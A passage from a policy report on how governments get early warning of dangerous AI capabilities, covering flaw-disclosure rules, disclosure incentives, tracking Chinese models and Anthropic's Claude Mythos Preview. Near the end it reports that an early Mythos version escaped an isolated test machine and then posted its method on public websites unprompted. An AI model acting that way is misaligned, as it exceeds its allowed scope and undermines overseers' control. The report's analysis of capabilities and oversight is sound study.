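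Officials could not have repaired the chips, but with more time they could have prepared reliable advice. Manion described organizations dropping other security work to understand the news, and rushed updates that caused new damage. Some computers with AMD chips would not start after updating, and an early update for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. He advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install the updates without thorough testing. Such advice is useful on the day a flaw becomes public, but US-CERT had to start preparing it that same day.

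At the hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider legally requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report flaws promptly, while Thune preferred to avoid legislation. Companies had changed their behaviour somewhat by then. Thune noted that when researchers found new variants of the flaws, several companies told the government more than a month before publication. Public embarrassment had apparently given them a reason to report, at least for the kind of flaw Congress was already watching.

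### The 48-hour rule and Log4j

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued their rule on security flaws in network products on 12 July 2021, and it took effect on 1 September. Companies that supply these products must repair flaws and help users protect themselves, according to the summary in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). They must also report a flaw in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering it. According to the technology news site The Stack, the report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. The rule also restricts publishing details of a flaw before a repair exists and bans releasing code that demonstrates an attack.

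The best-known test of the rule came within three months. Log4j is a free program that records what happens inside other software, and developers had built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, about a flaw that let attackers run their own code on affected machines. Apache's volunteers began working on a fix. On 9 December a Chinese security company discussed the flaw on social media, and Apache released the fix the next day. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an inquiry by a US government panel that included industry experts.

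Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to the Chinese ministry on 13 December, 19 days after it told Apache. A third party had already informed the ministry on 9 December, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. The suspension was for six months, after which the ministry would reconsider, according to *Apache Log4j bug* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realized how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its compliance.

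It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule. The newspaper noted that the rule requires companies to report flaws in their own software but only "encourages" them to report flaws in other people's. Alibaba did not make Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board reasoned that the duty would have covered Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j, in which case the report was 17 days late. The ministry published no explanation. When the board asked about a penalty, a Chinese embassy official ignored the question and said that Alibaba's report to the software's maker was "worthy of recognition".

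American officials also had almost no advance warning. The US cybersecurity agency issued its first statement on 10 December, a day after the flaw became public, and a week later ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with it within two weeks. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. A short interval between discovery and publication may be unavoidable with free software, because volunteers write the repairs in public, where attackers can read them.

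The board thought the engineer had acted responsibly and worried that the reported punishment would deter others from reporting flaws first to the people who can fix them. A rule that rewards telling the state first can therefore delay repairs if companies hesitate to contact anyone else until they have satisfied the ministry.

### Whether the reports reach Chinese intelligence

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how reports move through the Chinese government in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The rule requires the industry ministry to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partner organizations receive details of flaws. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Topsec, a military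 contractor linked to the hacking of the US insurer Anthem. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can use the industry ministry's platform, and Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm whether security companies on it can see every report.

The evidence that intelligence officers use the reports to attack is less direct. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found statistical signs that State Security, which runs a public database of flaws, was delaying publication of serious ones, probably so that its hackers could use them first. But that study concerned a different database and came four years before the 48-hour rule. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the rule a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data.

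Cary and Del Rosso also cite flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred of these flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They infer that the industry ministry is not passing reports to manufacturers, because manufacturers would have fixed the flaws and the database would then have published them. At least one foreign company that complied with the rule told them it received no reports from the ministry about its own products, while reports from China in general had fallen sharply. Publications could also have dropped because researchers looked for fewer flaws or kept more of them private.

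Leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest that the government also gets vulnerabilities from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes a researcher who studied the documents and concluded that the contest was a likely "vulnerability feeder system" for a ministry. Lawfare reports that i-Soon employees believed provincial security agencies passed the contest's discoveries to contractors. China's foreign ministry says the reporting rules aim to prevent leaks and explicitly support giving information to manufacturers, including foreign ones.

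The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined classified as well as public information, found no evidence that China had exploited the Log4j flaw before 9 December. But Alibaba had not yet told the ministry about the flaw, so the finding is weak evidence of what the state does with reports that arrive on time. Chinese intelligence can clearly obtain at least some reports and probably uses them, but the public evidence that it uses them is circumstantial.

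Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy the rule. They argue that Washington has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks, and that companies in 2018 and 2019 took only about nine days on average to repair a reported flaw. They add that a central store of flaws and attacks would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary flaws, but Meltdown and Spectre took more than six months and affected the government's own computers. A dangerous AI capability is more like Meltdown and Spectre than like an ordinary flaw, because defenders may have to repair thousands of separate systems.

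### When silence gives a company away

Economists have studied when a company will reveal bad news without being legally required to. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, others can infer from a company's silence that its news is bad. Suppose four AI developers have each tested a model, and the risks they found are 10, 20, 30 and 40 on an agreed scale. Officials know that all four have results and can check any result a developer shows them, but they do not know which developer has which result. Each developer wants officials to think its model is as safe as possible.

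If nobody discloses, officials assume each of the four developers has the average risk of 25. The developer with a risk of 10 therefore gains by disclosing its result. The average of the remaining three is then 30, so the developer with 20 discloses too. The average rises to 35, and the developer with 30 discloses. Officials can then infer that the last developer has a risk of 40. Economists call this process unravelling, and it makes a duty to disclose unnecessary.

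Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how the process stops when outsiders cannot tell whether a company has any news. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and that the four possible results are equally likely. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result, or may simply have nothing to report. Developers with 10 or 20 still disclose. Those with 30 or 40 stay silent, and officials assign every silent developer a risk of:

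(0.5 × 25 + 0.125 × 30 + 0.125 × 40) / 0.75 ≈ 28

The first term covers developers that have not tested, whose expected risk is 25. A developer with a result of 30 does slightly better by withholding it and passing as untested, and one with a result of 40 does much better. Developers therefore volunteer reassuring results to officials and withhold the alarming ones that an early warning system needs.

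US-CERT was in a worse position than the officials in Dye's model, because it had no particular reason in 2017 to suspect that Intel had news and so could infer nothing from Intel's silence. Officials watching a frontier developer are somewhere between Grossman's case and Dye's. They know that the developer tests its models, but not which tests it has run or how thoroughly it elicited their capabilities. A published schedule of tests would let officials infer more from silence, because a missing result would have to be either bad or late.

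Requiring companies to disclose test results can make them test less, as the legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed. Suppose a test costs 10 and is equally likely to show that a product is safe or dangerous. Announcing that it is safe earns the company 30, and announcing that it is dangerous loses 30. If the company can withhold a bad result without losing anything, testing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5, so it runs the test. If it must publish any result, testing is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 − 10 = −10, so it doesn't run the test.

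Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring the test as well as the report. China does something similar with flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found 151 security companies that supply the State Security database under annual quotas. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The quotas across all tiers total at least 1,955 flaws a year. But a quota doesn't ensure that the findings are important, and a company required to test an AI model could similarly run an easy test and report the result.

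Commercial pressure probably limits how much a duty to disclose would discourage testing of some AI abilities. A developer that wants to sell a model for programming will measure how well it finds and repairs bugs, and will learn much about its hacking ability in the process. It has less commercial reason to test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a duty to disclose is more likely to discourage that testing.

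### What a report costs the company

The choice to report can be reduced to a comparison of costs. Suppose a developer has found a dangerous capability, and that reporting it would delay the model's release while the government reviews it, at a cost of 50. If the developer stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the government finds out and imposes a penalty of 100. The expected cost of silence is 0.30 × 100, or 30, so silence is cheaper by 20. In general, a company that considers only its own costs will report when

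D < p × F

where D is the cost of the delay, p the chance of a penalty and F its size. With the other two figures unchanged, reporting becomes the cheaper choice if the penalty exceeds about 167, if the chance of a penalty exceeds 50%, or if the delay costs less than 30. If the original delay lasts 20 days and each day costs 2.5, the government can change the developer's choice by finishing its review in fewer than 12 days.

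| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50 | 30 | Silence |
| Penalty rises to 200 | 50 | 60 | Reporting |
| Chance of a penalty rises to 60% | 50 | 60 | Reporting |
| Review takes 10 days instead of 20 | 25 | 30 | Reporting |
| Delay costs 40, chance is 35%, penalty is 120 | 40 | 42 | Reporting |
| Report also carries a 20% risk of restrictions costing 200 | 90 | 30 | Silence |

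A larger penalty is the simplest change to write into law, but it gives companies more reason not to test, and it has little effect if the government almost never discovers what they withhold. How much a penalty deters also depends on the company. A fixed fine in an AI statute may be small compared with the revenue from an earlier launch. Alibaba Cloud reportedly lost a partnership rather than money, which may have worried it more because a large Chinese company depends on its standing with regulators.

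Raising the chance of catching developers who conceal a capability jump works even when penalties are modest, but it requires inspections, outside testers or employees willing to talk. A faster review makes disclosure less burdensome without punishing anyone. However, the government needs enough qualified staff to finish on time, and a hurried review may miss the danger.

The last row of the table shows that fear of the government's response can outweigh all the other factors. The penalty for silence would have to exceed 300 to make reporting worthwhile again. A developer could reasonably include this risk in its calculation after the export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026.

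The formula leaves out motives that matter in practice. Intel faced no legal penalty in 2017, so by this formula even a delay that cost it very little would have been reason enough not to tell US-CERT. Yet companies reported the later variants early, because they valued their reputation and their relations with Congress. Some people at a developer will also want to report a dangerous capability because of the harm it could do. The formula is most useful when those motives are weak, or when competition makes each day of delay expensive.

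### Liability protection, confidentiality and immunity

A government can also encourage reports by protecting the companies that make them. The main US law of this kind is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers information about cyber threats and defences against them. The Act limits the liability of companies that share such information under its terms, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The companies also keep their legal privileges, and the public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* also lists protection under antitrust law and limits on how regulators may use the information.

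Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again for several days. The next extension ran to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) recorded in May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law in the long term. Lawyers may advise a company against reporting if its legal protection could expire before the next report.

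Even a permanent version of the law would have limits. The law was in force throughout the second half of 2017, and Intel still told no one at US-CERT. Legal protection makes sharing less risky but doesn't give a company a reason to share. The law's scope is also a problem for AI. A particular software flaw that a model discovers would probably qualify as threat information. A report that the model has become much better at finding flaws in general fits that category less clearly, though it may be the more important warning.

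Confidential treatment addresses Intel's fear of leaks, and Manion's figures suggest that a small professional team can keep secrets well. A company also needs to know who else in the government will see its report, since one agency may defend networks while another breaks into them. Manion suggested that companies might report to governments that they trust to keep the secret and use it only for defence. A government can lose that trust by running a system like China's, whose defensive database has intelligence officers among its partners. But officials who are forbidden to share a report cannot use it to help hospitals or power companies prepare.

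The Cyber Safety Review Board proposed studying a third approach, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension, even if the regulator learns of it another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system the board described for software flaws would be voluntary, anonymous, non-punitive and separate from regulation, though the board acknowledged the danger of gathering reports of so many unrepaired flaws in one place.

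Frontier developers would be harder to protect in this way. They are so few that a description of a record-breaking model would often identify its maker, whereas aviation has hundreds of thousands of people who might file a report. Immunity protects pilots from punishment for past mistakes, but a developer that has broken no rule worries that the government will restrict its product. A government cannot sensibly promise not to restrict a model whatever the report contains, but it could promise not to punish a developer for what an honest report reveals about earlier testing, and to finish its review by a fixed date.

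The developer's employees resemble pilots more closely than the company does. There are thousands of them, and each risks a career by speaking up. A confidential channel that protected them would also give the company more reason to report, because its silence would be more likely to be discovered. With the original figures in the worked example, reporting becomes cheaper for the company than staying silent once employees raise the chance of a penalty from 30% to just over 50%.

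## DeepSeek R1 and what can be seen from outside

American reporting laws and incentives have little effect on DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou. To learn what a foreign developer can do, a government must recruit spies, study what outsiders can observe, or test the model after its release. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 exposed weaknesses in all three methods.

### The release of R1

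R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first prominent models of this kind in September 2024, including o1-preview, and released the full o1 in December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It reported that R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also let anyone download the weights, which OpenAI had not done with o1.

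The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scores about 140, o1 about 143 and o1-preview about 136. DeepSeek was therefore close behind the leading American developer.

President Trump, who took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, called it a wake-up call. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it had caught US intelligence agencies "off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

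DeepSeek had published evidence of its progress before it released R1. In February 2024 its researchers described a training method that they later used for R1. In May the company released V2, a general model that scores about 125 on Epoch's index. On 20 November it put a preview of a reasoning model online and reported that it matched o1-preview in mathematics. On 26 December it released V3, which scores 133 and became the base model for R1. It disclosed that V3's final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia chips at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. Anyone following the company therefore knew 61 days before R1's release that it could build a reasoning model, and the cost figure was public a month before investors panicked.

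Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their main example of technological surprise. They attribute the surprise to officials' limited contact with the researchers who followed Chinese work and to a failure of imagination, rather than to missing information. China watchers assumed that export controls on advanced chips would hold Chinese developers back, and did not consider that engineers might write software to get more out of weaker chips. DeepSeek had done this with V3. Its chips were made for the Chinese market and had slower connections to one another, so its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The CIA had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium ore.

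The evidence cited for the claim that R1 did not shock AI researchers is thin. It is a discussion among Stanford faculty published 24 days after the release, when it was easy to call R1 unsurprising. The dated record of DeepSeek's papers and models is better evidence, and it mostly supports the claim.

Warner's explanation is that the agencies had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and had penetrated few of its technology companies. A source inside DeepSeek might have supplied the release date, the true number of chips and early test results. But DeepSeek had already shown a preview, so the agencies could have foreseen without a source that a Chinese developer would soon rival OpenAI's reasoning models. The Hoover explanation fits R1 because DeepSeek publishes so much. The shortage of sources that Warner describes would matter far more with a more secretive company.

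Anyone could use R1 from the day it was released, so a government that first learned of it then had no warning time. Some of its abilities deserved attention, though few people treated the release as a safety emergency. R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test where humans averaged 22.6%, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

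### Papers, chips, power and staff

Publications gave the best notice of R1, but a developer chooses what to publish and when. Papers also tend to explain how a model works rather than what harm it could do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies up to September 2026. It found specific safety results for 31 of those releases, only nine of which had them at or before launch, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis cautioned that a missing result does not prove that a company ran no test.

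Outsiders can also learn something when researchers suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. This works only if the researchers used to publish freely. The leading American AI developers already withhold most details of their methods, so an outsider can learn very little from one more unpublished result.

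Chip purchases limit how much computing a developer can do. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) describes the supply of advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on Chinese developers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors. A government that tracks chips can therefore rule out some very large projects, but it cannot tell whether a company is using its chips to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers.

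Chip counts have also become harder to interpret because developers now train models differently. In early 2024, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Qian cites, projected that this share would fall to 7% by late 2026, while post-training, which refines the model's abilities, would rise from 5% to 55%. R1 improved on V3 through post-training. It came out 25 days later and scored almost seven points higher on Epoch's index, without a new pre-training run that an observer might have noticed. Laws that use training computation to decide which models to regulate face a similar difficulty.

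Power connections reveal the largest data centres, often long before they open, but they would not have exposed DeepSeek. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 needed about 700 watts each, or roughly 1.4 megawatts in total. Even with cooling and other equipment, which perhaps doubled that, the load is unremarkable for a commercial data centre. National electricity totals are even less useful. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips.

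Hiring shows what a company plans to work on, but not whether the work has succeeded. A developer that recruits virologists may be teaching its model biology or building safety tests. Headcount is a poor guide to ability. By Qian's account, DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The movement of individuals is probably more revealing, because people who leave a frontier developer know which methods worked, though they can describe only the models that existed when they left.

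### Forecasting from trends

Outsiders must extend the trend in earlier models' test results to estimate what an unreleased model can do. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The nonprofit evaluator METR uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times human experts on software tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. Using its original set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.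 With newer tasks, the doubling time since 2023 is closer to four months.

A steady doubling time gives a simple forecast:

expected wait = doubling time × log₂(size of the gain)

If the horizon doubles every four months, a fourfold gain, which is two doublings, should take eight months. If the gain arrives in two months instead, an official who relied on that forecast and planned to be ready in month eight loses six months, or three-quarters of the preparation time.

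Something like this happened in 2026. In January the best model METR had measured was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, with a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls expecting 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. About a month later that forecast already looked much too low. By April the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia. An increase from 5 hours to 17 is 1.8 doublings, which would have taken about twelve months at the older pace or seven at the newer one. It took about five, so a forecast based on the older trend would have been about seven months late, and one based on the newer trend about two.

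These figures are approximate because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. Measuring a model takes METR at least a week or two, and it does not promise to cover every important release. It added R1 to its results 45 days after R1 was released.

Forecasts are least accurate when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its analysis used models released as late as November 2025, about 19 months after the change. At first, a change of pace looks the same as one unusually good model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that one striking result in early 2026 was a single data point and might reflect a burst of spending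 on computing that the developer could not sustain.

METR later had inside access to Anthropic, and in November 2026 it estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled. According to Globaia, METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

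Outsiders could not have derived that estimate from public scores. If a developer's internal model is two months ahead of its public one, a trend of 14 points a year implies a difference of about 2.3 points, which is smaller than Epoch's margin of error for a top model, around three points in either direction. Officials can use a trend to estimate a plausible range of dates for when an ability will appear, but not to determine whether a model now in a company's data centre is an ordinary improvement or a capability jump.

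### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Trend forecasts are most useful when abilities grow gradually. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some do not. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

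Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often created the apparent leap in ability. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit in arithmetic, the same family of models improved smoothly.

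The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, recently tested models by having them attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of success at each step and stops when it fails, its chance of completing the attack is its single-step success rate raised to the 32nd power.

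| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 11 | 7% |
| 96% | 17 to 18 | 27% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A rise from 96% to 99% is enough to turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The real results were fairly close to this simple calculation. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 and completed one attack in ten. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of those tested earlier had completed six or seven attacks in ten.

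In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size. On some tests, models performed no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So scoring rules probably don't explain every sudden leap, though they explain many.

Partial credit can give early notice of an ability, but it doesn't settle when that ability becomes dangerous. In another part of the joint test, models tried to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available points but never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The leading models managed this in 20 tasks on average. An official who saw only the full successes would have thought Kimi K3 harmless at this kind of attack, but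 the partial score showed that it could get part of the way. A broad index can also hide progress in a single skill. Epoch's combines 37 tests, so it can rise steadily while one dangerous skill jumps.

### Testing foreign and open-weight models after release

American developers let CAISI test some models before release under voluntary agreements. CAISI has to wait for Chinese models to become public, but if the weights are open, it can download the model and run it on its own servers. The developer then cannot watch the tests or change the model during testing. The Trump administration has since given CAISI a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

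CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model tested, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for when the best American models had performed about as well as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, which is about eight months older.

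DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI built and kept private. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on similar ones, without improving it as much at unfamiliar work.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and cited an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant instead of widening. This is a reasonable objection to CAISI's trend, but not to its estimate for V4 Pro, because Epoch's index also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months earlier.

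CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has become much faster at publishing evaluations since R1. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared more than eight months after DeepSeek released R1. In 2026, CAISI published its evaluations between a week and a month after a model's release.

| Model | Release | Government results published | Days between | Estimated lag |
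|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | 2 to 3 months (from Epoch's scores) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | 4 months (from Epoch's scores) |

The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. None of these tests met that deadline, and METR's experience suggests that a thorough evaluation could not, though a quick check of one or two dangerous abilities might. UK AISI and CAISI had to leave out some of their usual tests of Kimi K3 and described their results as preliminary, but they published four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. If a developer offers a model as an online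 service first, governments have a short time to test it before anyone can download it.

Testing cannot reverse a release. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban them because Claude runs on systems it oversees. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines and strip of their safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the unmodified model never refused to help develop software attacks. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in July 2026 that open models also help defenders find and repair flaws, and urged policymakers not to prohibit these models.

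Governments can still use the results to decide which defences to strengthen first. The lag also helps them estimate when an ability found in an American model will become available to everyone. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 131 days earlier. Barry found a somewhat longer hacking lag for the later GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. UK AISI found leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

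The 150-day repairs in the opening example would not be finished within 131 days of an American release. If the developer had reported the ability two months before release, officials would have had about 190 days, enough to finish the repairs.

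## Claude Mythos Preview and voluntary notice to the government

Governments can test a Chinese model only once it is available, but an American developer can warn the US government before releasing one. By late March 2026, Anthropic had warned the government about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. No federal law required the warning, and the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

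### From internal use to launch

The first firm date is 24 February 2026, when Anthropic made an early version of the model available for widespread use by its own staff. Signs during training had already suggested that its general abilities would be very strong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before giving staff this access, a step it had never taken before.

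The date when staff first recognised the model's hacking ability does not appear to be public. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described what Anthropic's security researchers had found "over the past month", so their tests had probably begun by early March. In March, Anthropic also wrote publicly that Claude Opus 4.6, its best released model, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which staff were already using.

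The public learned of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft announcement describing the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that some customers were already testing the model.

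Three days later Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios did not say when the warnings began, so they may have started before or after the leak. The order matters for judging the company's candour, because officials could read about the model in Fortune from 26 March.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
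|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin widespread use of an early version | 0 |
| Probably early March | Security researchers begin the tests they later publish | About 10 |
| Not public | Anthropic first briefs US officials | At most 33 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak | 30 |
| 29 March | Axios reports the private warnings | 33 |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches the model to selected organizations | 42 |
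| 16 April | The press reports a co-founder's confirmation of the briefings | 51 |

The disclosure lag was therefore at most 33 days, counting from the start of internal use, and at most about three weeks if staff discovered the hacking ability in early March. It was longer if they recognised the ability during training. Even then, it was probably far shorter than the 187 days that Intel knew about Meltdown and Spectre before US-CERT did. But like Intel, Anthropic told some companies early, and by 7 April many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks.

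Some government testers also had the model before launch. Anthropic mentions government organizations in its account of outside testing, and reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI also reported this milestone, so the British government probably had direct evidence of the ability before the public announcement.

In a test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed instructions to break out of an isolated computer and message a researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. Some harm was therefore possible from 24 February, before officials are known to have heard anything.

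### What the model could do

An attacker who finds a flaw must still write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that confines a compromised web page, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after Anthropic removed both.

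Anthropic also ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 went no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

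Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the search that found it cost less than $20,000. Hired experts checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Outsiders could check few of the claims in April, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fully patched and the company was withholding details of the rest.

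Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided much more detail. Its engineers reported in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws that they fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Across all releases and methods of discovery, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

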